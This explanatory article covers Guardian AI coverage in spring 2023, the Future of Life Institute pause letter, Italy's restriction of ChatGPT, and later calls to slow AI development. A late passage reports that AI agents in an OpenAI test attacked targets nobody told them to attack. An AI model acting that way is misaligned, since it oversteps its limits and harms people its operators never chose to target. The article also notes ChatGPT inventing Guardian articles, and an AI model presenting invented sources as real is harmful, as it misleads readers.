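# The Guardian and AI risk in April 2023: the pause letter, Italy's ChatGPT ban and the UK taskforce

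## The Guardian's AI coverage in spring 2023, by the numbers

In the spring of 2023, researchers and executives argued over an open letter that asked for a pause in training the largest AI systems, Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions on the chatbot ChatGPT, and the British government was working out how to regulate AI and how much to spend on it. The Guardian, a centre-left British daily newspaper founded in Manchester in 1821, reported on AI throughout this period. Its website is free to read and has a large audience outside Britain.

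All three disputes were largely about large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and which can then write and answer questions. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, runs on such a model. British officials preferred the term "foundation model", meaning an AI system trained on huge volumes of data and usable for many tasks. Some of the argument was about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future.

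The main events, all in 2023, were these:

- **14 March:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new and more capable model.
- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, publishes the pause letter. It asks AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- **29 March:** The British government publishes a white paper on AI regulation. A white paper sets out proposed policy before any law.
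- **31 March:** The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announces its order against ChatGPT under the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.
- **24 April:** The British government announces an initial £100 million for a new Foundation Model Taskforce.
- **28 April:** ChatGPT returns in Italy.

This account relies on independent sources for everything it attributes to the Guardian, not on a reading of the paper's own articles.

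### Counting the headlines

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, counted British headlines about AI month by month. They searched Lexis, a newspaper database, for "ChatGPT", "OpenAI", "AI", "artificial intelligence", "LLM" (large language model) and "Bard" (Google's chatbot). They kept only articles that had one of these terms in the headline and were clearly about AI. That left 671 headlines from 1 January to 30 May 2023, 97 of them from the Guardian.

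| Month (2023) | Guardian | All UK outlets | Guardian's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7 | 38 | 18% |
| February | 21 | 133 | 16% |
| March | 19 | 127 | 15% |
| April | 21 | 178 | 12% |
| May | 29 | 195 | 15% |
| Total | 97 | 671 | 14% |

In April, when all three disputes were under way, the Guardian's output rose only slightly, from 19 headlines to 21 (about 11%), while the UK total rose by 40%. Most of the 51 extra headlines came from the Times (13 more than in March), the Independent (10 more) and a group of smaller and regional titles (16 more). The Telegraph had 31 headlines in each of February, March and April.

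At the national rate of growth, the Guardian would have run about 27 AI headlines in April, six more than it did, but with counts this small the difference could easily be chance. The bigger jump came between January and February, when Guardian headlines tripled and the UK total grew three and a half times. In February, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and Google announced Bard. Newsrooms were therefore already writing a lot about AI before GPT-4, the pause letter and the Italian order.

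Roe and Perkins then sorted the headlines by hand, labelling what recurred and merging the labels into six themes. Another 32 headlines fitted none of them.

| Theme | Guardian | All UK outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 32% | 37% |
| Explanation | 37% | 26% |
| Failures and misuse | 14% | 11% |
| Benefits | 5% | 13% |
| Journalists' experiments with AI | 6% | 4% |
| Humour | 5% | 4% |
| Unclassified | 0% | 5% |

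The "impending danger" category covers headlines whose language points to coming damage to society. Explanatory headlines describe what a product is or what has changed in it, such as the Guardian's "Snapchat making AI chatbot similar to ChatGPT available to every user". The failures and misuse category covers mistakes that AI systems have already made and ways people could abuse them. The humour category includes a Guardian headline about a Eurovision song written by ChatGPT.

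The Guardian printed somewhat fewer danger headlines and more explanatory ones than the rest of the press. Explanatory headlines made up 37% of its total, the highest share of any outlet in the study. Headlines about danger, failures or misuse together made up 46%, close to the 48% for all outlets combined. Only five headlines in five months described AI's benefits, the lowest share of any outlet.

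Roe and Perkins suggest that left-leaning papers like the Guardian focused more on the ethical problems of AI, and they point to its 14 headlines on failures and misuse. This is thin evidence, because the number is small and the Independent and the right-wing Daily Mail both had a higher share of such headlines. Overall, they found that politics made little difference to the themes. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues had found a clearer split in 2018, when right-leaning British outlets emphasised economics and national security and left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination and privacy.

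All these figures have limits. A headline in the danger theme is not necessarily a warning from the newspaper. The Independent's report that Elon Musk would launch a product called TruthGPT was counted there because its headline quoted Musk on "annihilation". The keyword rule would also miss a story about the pause letter whose headline mentioned only Musk and a group of scientists. The theme counts combine January to May, so they don't show how many of the Guardian's 21 headlines in April were about danger or about Italy.

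The text and the tables are also inconsistent in places. Roe and Perkins report a fivefold rise from January to May in their results but a threefold rise in their conclusion; the monthly counts support fivefold. Their text gives the benefits theme as 11% of headlines, but 89 out of 671 is 13%. They write that six of their seven groups of outlets peaked in May, although the Times and the smaller titles peaked in April. The Guardian's figures, however, add up to 97 both by month and by theme.

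### Whether coverage became more alarmed

That count begins in January 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, so it cannot show whether the launch made coverage more worried. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) allows a before-and-after comparison because it covers six months on either side of the launch. Its dataset contains 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the Guardian. The researchers analysed body text as well as headlines, and found 49,120 sentences that mention AI.

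Software then labelled each sentence with "semantic frames". A frame is a template for a type of situation, with slots for the people and things involved. In the question "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" triggers the warning frame, "artists" fills the speaker slot, and "against using AI-generated images" fills the topic slot. The researchers chose by hand the common frames related to danger, including those for risk, weapons, crime and deception.

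The share of articles containing at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it. Part of this rise may be because the average article also mentioned AI more often (11.8 times, up from 8.8), which gave danger frames more chances to appear. But danger frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%, which longer discussions of AI would not by themselves produce. The warning frame's share tripled.

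Two annotators then read 400 sentences that contained a danger frame, 200 from each period, and judged what part AI played in each. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the earlier sentences, respectively, and in 64% and 67.5% of the later ones. In the remaining sentences, AI helped against some danger or there was no clear risk. The later share of about two thirds applies only to sentences already about danger, not to all AI coverage.

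Much of the increase came from concrete abuses such as fraud. Vague threats with no stated mechanism also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other. The share of AI articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, stayed at about 1.9%. But the number of AI articles a month rose more than sixfold by the figures in the text (tenfold according to the abstract), so an ordinary newspaper reader would have come across the idea more often.

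None of these percentages is specific to the Guardian. Ryazanov and colleagues pool the 18 sites when they measure danger, and those sites include the BBC, BuzzFeed and the Times of India. It is reasonable to suppose that the Guardian shared in such a broad shift, but the study does not establish it.

### Studies that isolate the Guardian

Research on AI in the press has tended to combine the Guardian's coverage with that of American publications. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites two such studies, one that grouped it with three American newspapers from 1977 to 2019 and one that grouped it with the New York Times, Wired and Gizmodo. Newer work sometimes leaves the Guardian out, like the study of American, Dutch and Brazilian papers described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) calls the study of AI discourse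 at scale "relatively small". Three later studies give separate figures for the Guardian.

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, compared 1,682 headlines from ten American and European newspapers between June 2022 and May 2023. They found 54 Guardian headlines about AI in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and 4.93 times as many in the six months after, which comes to about 266. Roe and Perkins found only 97 over a period just a month shorter. The two teams used different databases, and the second searched for more product names. So the 97 is best treated as a sample, probably well short of everything the Guardian published.

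Sanguinetti and Palomo also built an index of "AI anxiety", their term for the feeling the press conveys when it portrays AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of people. The index combines nine features of a headline, including whether AI performs the action, whether its verb is one normally used of humans, whether the headline is a question, and how few real people, places and organisations it mentions. Over the whole year the Guardian scored second highest of the ten papers, behind the Manchester Evening News, though its score fell by 6.23% after ChatGPT's launch.

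That ranking sounds worse than it is, because a newspaper can score highly for headlines that ask questions, use the future tense or address the reader. Sanguinetti and Palomo attribute the Guardian's position partly to headlines written for search engines and clicks. They also mention its opinion articles by well-known people, which raise negative themes more often. The nine features are also not very consistent with one another. Their reliability coefficient is 0.587, and researchers usually look for 0.7 or more.

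*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) uses a collection of articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that report harms from AI. The Guardian supplied 803 of the 2,114 British articles, or 38%, and the Telegraph came next with 288. Paywalls probably account for a good part of the gap, since the researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had links to across six countries, and articles on a free site are much easier to collect. The study breaks down the types of risk by country but not by newspaper, so it doesn't show which harms the Guardian emphasised.

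In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) counted 196 articles in British newspapers that touched on existential risk between 30 November 2022 and 30 May 2023. The Daily Mail had 32, the Independent 31, and the Guardian, together with its Sunday sister paper the Observer, 30. That is 15% of the total, close to the Guardian's 14% of AI headlines in general, so the Guardian does not seem to have given existential risk unusual prominence. The Daily Mail is the exception, with under 5% of the AI headlines but 16% of the articles on existential risk. The two samples differ in method, and most of the articles Horváthová collected mention the subject only in passing.

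In March, Emily Bell, who directs a centre for digital journalism at Columbia University, wrote in the Guardian that chatbots could create a new "fake news frenzy", according to CJR's *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* (2023).

By early April, a researcher had come across a Guardian article that nobody at the paper could find. Staff searched for it and concluded that ChatGPT had made it up, though it seemed plausible even to the reporter whose name was on it. A student then asked the archive team about a second article, which was also missing from the paper's systems. Chris Moran, the Guardian's head of editorial innovation, wrote about both cases, and The Publisher Newsletter's *ChatGPT is making up fake Guardian articles. Here's how it's responding* led with the story on 7 April. MediaPost's *Fake 'Guardian' Article Attributed To ChatGPT, Publication Forms AI Working Group*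 reported that the Guardian had by then set up a working group and a small engineering team to study the technology, but had announced no product built on it.

The Guardian also published the views of people who thought talk of extinction was overdone. On 15 May it ran an opinion article by the novelist Stephen Marche, which Horváthová analyses in detail. Marche discussed the pause letter, called the extinction debate a distraction, and argued that warnings of doom work as advertising for the companies that build AI.

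## The dispute over the pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called for an immediate, public and verifiable pause of at least six months that included "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

The letter asked labs to pause only the training of new frontier models. Companies could keep selling their existing systems, and most AI research would continue. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check, so that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, fund safety research and make companies liable for harm.

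The letter is dated 22 March, but most people first heard of it a week later. Kahn (2023) reported on it in Fortune on 29 March, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates the signature of Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher who founded Mila, to the same day. In the meantime, the Future of Life Institute had the letter under embargo. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that someone had shared the text on social media before the institute was ready to publish it widely.

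Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatories. The total had passed 1,800 by 31 March and 20,000 by mid-April, and the Future of Life Institute had 27,565 names on 5 May. The count then grew slowly, reaching 31,810 in 2026.

### The cited researchers and the false names

FLI opened the letter by stating that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and cited twelve works in support. On 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* named four researchers who objected to the letter after FLI had cited their work. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Shiri Dori-Hacohen had co-written a paper arguing that AI already in use could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war.

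Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* quotes Gebru's complaint that FLI had cited the 2021 paper for a sentence that assumed language models have "human-competitive intelligence", even though one of the paper's main points was that claiming such intelligence for them is itself among the biggest harms they cause. Dori-Hacohen told Reuters that AI doesn't need to reach human-level intelligence to worsen the risks she studied.

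FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, replied that citing people means only that they endorse that sentence, not the whole letter. This is a fair answer to anyone who feared being taken for a supporter, but not to Gebru, who objected to the sentence itself. Dori-Hacohen's paper does support the claim that AI poses grave risks, though not the part about human-competitive intelligence. Another cited researcher, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter and told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

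The Guardian also reported that the letter was facing harsh criticism from the sources it cited, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

Some of the signatures were false. PC Gamer, citing Vice, lists Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, among them. FLI blamed the broken embargo, which had let people maliciously add names before its checks were ready. It then tightened the process, but in the FAQ it vouched only for the names at the top of the list. The false signatures made the early totals less trustworthy, but they matter less for the argument, since the best-known researchers on the list, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed.

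### Distant catastrophe and present harms

Many critics thought FLI was worrying about the wrong things. Mitchell said that ignoring "active harms right now" was a privilege some people don't have. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote that FLI described a speculative future version of each problem and ignored the version already hurting people. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* called for regulation centred on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. The harms it listed included worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

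FLI denied being indifferent to any of this. In the FAQ it described discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power as "deeply concerning", and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. On 12 April it published a policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which discusses misinformation and discrimination before human extinction. The paper proposes compulsory outside audits, including for systems likely to affect people's rights.

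The two sides were closer on regulation than their tone suggests. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the *Stochastic Parrots* authors as agreeing with several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media. But FLI thought the danger came mainly from the growing power of the systems, while its critics thought it came mainly from the conduct of the companies that build and use them. If the critics are right, a pause on larger models would miss the main danger, since it would not address biased systems already on sale or the pay of the people who label training data. None of the seven recommendations in FLI's policy paper is about labour conditions.

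Bender also called the letter "dripping with AI hype". FLI conceded in the FAQ that it might be mistaken in expecting artificial general intelligence soon, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right.

FLI's funding also attracted suspicion, because Elon Musk had signed the letter and his foundation gave FLI money. Reuters at first described the Musk Foundation as FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor". According to PC Gamer, the foundation gave about €3.5 million in 2021 and was the largest donor listed. Tegmark said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. FLI said its staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations.

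### Whether a pause could work

Mitchell also objected that it was unclear in practice what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI suggested judging a model's power by the total computation used to train it, which most researchers accepted as a rough measure. A pause could then apply to any training run above a set threshold. But OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so regulators would have needed the company's cooperation to set the threshold at GPT-4's level. FLI's policy paper used an outside estimate, which put GPT-4's training at about eight times the computation of the next largest model.

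The policy paper also sets out how governments could enforce limits. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and the supply chain for those chips is highly centralised. Computing power is therefore easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms. FLI proposed that governments make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a risk assessment, monitor data centres, and require chip suppliers and cloud companies to check their customers' identities. The chips would carry software that alerts regulators to unauthorised training runs.

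This is a reasonable outline of an enforcement system, but hardly any of it existed in April 2023. FLI admitted in the FAQ that its governance proposals would take longer than six months. A pause that spring would have depended largely on the companies keeping their word.

Other critics asked who would gain from a pause. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post from the week of the letter's release, argued that the threshold was based on OpenAI's product and would give other companies, including some signatories' employers, time to catch up. Tegmark called the idea that Musk was trying to slow the competition "quite hilarious".

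Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that year to warn about AI, thought a pause made no sense because the research would happen in China instead (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called this a collective action problem, in which each company might prefer that everyone slow down but none wants to do so alone.

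FLI replied in the FAQ that six months was too short for others to catch up, that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable, and that a public commitment by all the labs would relieve the pressure on each of them. The last argument is the most convincing, because it treats Pichai's problem as the reason for a joint pause. The first is weaker, since FLI had asked for *at least* six months. FLI also left open how Chinese labs would be brought in, and its own policy paper noted that Chinese companies had rented cloud computing to get around American export controls.

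On 2 April the Guardian published an article by Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. According to CHAI's *AI has much to offer humanity* (2023), a notice from his research centre, Russell explained why hundreds of prominent researchers had signed the letter and argued that governments must step in if big technology companies refuse to see the risks. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes a passage in which he grants that GPT-4 has a limited ability to form and carry out complex plans, but warns that later versions may not be so limited.

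A guest article and a news report don't show what the Guardian's editors thought of a pause. The paper also published the opposing view the following month, in Marche's article.

### Why people signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to know what the less famous signatories believed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly all the early signatories connected to MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, 21 through interviews and the rest through questionnaires.

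Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong.

They signed anyway because they all thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to say so publicly. Some hoped to give companies an excuse for caution. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, said the letter "gives some cover" to firms that want to slow down. Others wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public. Their worries, largely shared by FLI's critics, included misinformation, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power.

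None of them would leave AI entirely to the free market, but they disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop its work, but he asked for outside scrutiny of training data and methods. Vardi and two others raised the possibility of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. Another signatory, James Koppel, thought that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build it.

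The sample is small, leans towards MIT and includes only people who chose to reply, so it can't show what share of all signatories held each view. It does show that signing the letter was poor evidence that someone believed in existential risk, or even supported the pause. Struckman and Kupiec also report more than 50,000 signatures within two months, far above FLI's count. They may have included names that FLI had not yet verified.

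### Calls for a halt since 2023

No lab paused. On 30 May 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023) wrote that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". Musk said in June that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to a pause.

Governments were more active, though they did not impose the moratorium the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted. Italy's order against ChatGPT came two days after the letter's release, but it was based on data protection law. FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. In the same article, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

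FLI's next big appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of 2025, went further by calling for an open-ended ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be developed safely, and strong public support for developing it. By 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

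In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI. They wrote that the world still lacked these tools. Critics of the pause letter had made a similar argument three years earlier.

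On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

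*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei still calls FLI's 2023 pause letter premature, because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or carry out cyberattacks. He changed his mind later because AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and because a group of AI agents in a test at OpenAI had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack.

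A slowdown is a smaller request than a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing doesn't mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access to their work, much like an employee's, which would make promises of restraint easier to check. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought such a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

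Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate halt to advanced AI development, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that a halt could increase the risk of an AI takeover, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

FLI now asks for a narrower halt, backed by law. In *Statement*, FLI's president, Aguirre (2026), called on every country to license AI companies, hold their executives criminally liable for significant harm and stop the development of the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement. The statement responded to that week's UN General Assembly, where 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. In November, Amodei (2026) followed the September essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles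 for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

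## How Italy restricted ChatGPT and then lifted the order

The pause letter was only a request. Italy's order had legal force, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there within about a day.

The case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations in place of their own. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later fined OpenAI, the bug could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library and fixed it the same day. It emailed everyone whose data might have leaked, including 440 people in Italy.

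The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a risky breach to the competent regulator. OpenAI reported this one to the Irish authority because it was about to set up an Irish subsidiary and assumed that the authority would tell the other regulators. The Garante learned of the breach from press reports and opened an investigation, which soon went well beyond the bug.

On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued an emergency order, which the authority announced the next day. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, summarise its four grounds:

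- OpenAI had not properly informed people, whether or not they used ChatGPT, that it was collecting their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate personal data.
- OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, but it did not check anyone's age, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

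The missing age checks were pivotal to the decision, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2023), which also noted that the order rested on preliminary findings. The breach was not one of the grounds for the order.

OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it had done to comply. The most serious breaches of the GDPR carry a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

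News reports usually called the order a ban. Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) described the chatbot as "temporarily banned". The Garante had used similar language in its English press release, reprinted in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (SA is short for "supervisory authority").

The order limited OpenAI's processing of personal data about people in Italy while the investigation continued. It did not outlaw chatbots, but a chatbot can't answer users without processing their account details and messages, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. Read literally, the order also covered anything ChatGPT might tell a user in France about a person in Italy, which the block did not prevent.

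### Why a privacy regulator could act first

The EU was still drafting its AI law, and a news report reposted in FIPA's *OpenAI* said negotiators were scrambling to update the draft because of systems like ChatGPT. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio (2023) argued that the Garante had reminded the public that Europe already regulated AI through data protection law. Britain's white paper also relied on existing regulators.

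The GDPR covers the processing of personal data whatever the technology, and it applies to foreign companies that offer services, including free ones, to people in the EU. ChatGPT involved such data. OpenAI later told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. It said it could not exclude all personal information in advance because its models needed some to learn how language works.

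The Garante could move quickly because its rules let the president act alone in an emergency. Il Foglio explained that the order would lapse unless the four-member board ratified it within a month. The board ratified it on 8 April.

Italy could also act without waiting for other countries. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, a company based in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has its main office. OpenAI had no recognised EU base in March 2023, so each national regulator could act on its own territory. The Garante later lost its fine because of the same rule.

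### What the Garante demanded and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, and its senior managers spoke to the board by video two days later. In letters on 6 and 7 April the company offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the order.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions, which the authority made public on 12 April. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the order suspended. OpenAI replied on 28 April, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day.

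| The Garante's demand | Deadline (2023) | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains models on their data | 30 April | Published a privacy policy covering training |
| Let people, including non-users, object to the use of data about them obtained from third parties | 30 April | Added a form for Europeans to object or request deletion |
| Let people correct false information about them, or delete it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form or email, but was still researching correction |
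| Show the privacy notice before sign-up and to returning users | 30 April | Put links on the home, login and sign-up pages, and showed existing users a pop-up |
| Stop relying on contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| Let users opt out of training if it chose legitimate interest | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| Ask users' ages and turn away minors | 30 April | Barred under-13s, but admitted older children who said a parent had agreed |
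| Plan a system to verify ages | 31 May for the plan, 30 September to start | Proposed several methods, then chose Yoti, an age-checking company |
| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without prior agreement |

The legal basis matters most for how AI companies train their models. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of a fixed set of justifications to process personal data. One is the person's consent. Another is a contract, which covers data the company needs to provide a service the person signed up for. A company can also rely on legitimate interest, which requires no permission, but its interest must outweigh the person's rights, and the person may object.

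The Garante ruled out contract as a legal basis for training on users' data, which makes sense because OpenAI can answer a question without training on it. That left consent or legitimate interest, and OpenAI chose legitimate interest, which put the burden on people to opt out. The Garante had not endorsed that choice, and it reserved the right to review it in its press release of 12 April (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023).

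OpenAI made the objection form available to users across the EU, and ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the Garante as saying that some of the new information was also available to people outside Europe.

The Garante let ChatGPT return even though the new age check was weaker than the regulator's own wording required. In its press release, the Garante had said that new users would have to declare that they were over 18, but OpenAI also accepted teenagers who said they had a parent's permission. A child could also enter a false date of birth.

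The age-verification system and the information campaign were still outstanding when the Garante lifted the order, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Work on correcting errors was also unfinished. In November 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that it corrected errors where it could, for example by further training, and otherwise kept the personal information out of ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT might therefore leave out information about someone it had described falsely, rather than correct it.

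In September 2023, OpenAI chose Yoti to check users' ages. By November, users in Italy could prove their age with a selfie, an identity document or a small temporary charge to a credit card. Yoti told OpenAI only whether the person had passed. The selfie method had an error of 1.79 years, so it could not reliably tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

The Garante was dissatisfied with OpenAI's campaign. On 15 May La Repubblica published an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and OpenAI bought space in that newspaper and in La Stampa. Three days later the Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages, but in June the Garante said the plans for newspapers and television fell below expectations.

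### Whether the order was justified

The Italian columnist Ruben Razzante (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*, called the Garante's halt "opportuno" (timely, or appropriate) and expected it to set a precedent. According to Fortune (2023), the Garante said it did not want to hamper AI development but stressed the importance of following EU privacy rules.

The Garante's case on transparency was strong. On 30 March OpenAI's privacy policy was only in English and had no information for non-users about training. OpenAI argued that it had informed the public since 2016 through more than 170 posts, papers and other publications, but few people would think to look through AI research papers to find out whether a company had collected their data.

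The number of people potentially affected also supported the Garante's case. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy that March, and its training data could have included information about anyone in the country who was mentioned online.

OpenAI mainly argued that it had launched ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected it to become a mass consumer service. It said that the GDPR did not apply to its work before the launch, and that its duties under the law arose once people in the EU took up ChatGPT. It had started documenting its legal basis in January 2023 and had a draft by 24 February. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it processes people's data, rather than after its product succeeds. The Garante's argument is stronger, because otherwise people would have no protection while a company collects most of its data.

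OpenAI had a stronger case on age checks. It argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires an age-verification mechanism, and that the company had agreed to one voluntarily. The Garante accepted that Europe had no common standard for such checks, but held that OpenAI still had to make a reasonable effort to protect children.

The law firm Reed Smith's *AI bots and EU data protection* (2023) criticised the Garante's published order for containing little reasoning, and noted that the list of conditions appeared only after heavy criticism. This matters more for an emergency order, because OpenAI had no chance to answer the allegations before the order took effect.

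The way the order ended also casts doubt on whether there was an emergency. If the danger to children was urgent, asking users for their date of birth was a weak remedy, and proper age checks took until the autumn. But the order did get OpenAI to publish notices and add objection forms within four weeks, and an ordinary investigation would probably have taken much longer.

### The fine and its annulment

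The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, discussed the Italian order in April 2023 and then set up a taskforce on ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported that the review of OpenAI would continue within the taskforce. The Garante also kept its own investigation open.

Italy's privacy regulator sent OpenAI formal allegations in January 2024 and fined the company €15 million that November, announcing the decision on 20 December. This was the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover, while the GDPR ceiling of 4% of turnover would have been about €38 million.

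The Garante divided the fine as follows:

| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| Legal basis, transparency and protection of children | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 |
| Failure to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante | €320,000 |

More than a third of the money was for a publicity campaign, and only about 2% was for the incident that had started the case. The Garante rated the reporting failure as minor, partly because few Italians were involved and OpenAI had fixed the bug quickly. It also ordered a new six-month campaign.

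The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis before it began training. This finding was narrower than the March 2023 complaint that mass collection had no legal basis at all. The fine therefore left open whether legitimate interest can justify training a model on personal data from the web.

OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision. Tribunale di Roma (2026) based its judgment on the one-stop shop. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante sent its allegations. The court held that the case belonged to the Irish regulator from that date.

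The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before that date, and that only continuing ones had to go to Ireland. It relied on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion that deals "mainly" with continuing breaches. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and read the opinion to mean that any case still without a final decision moves to the new lead regulator.

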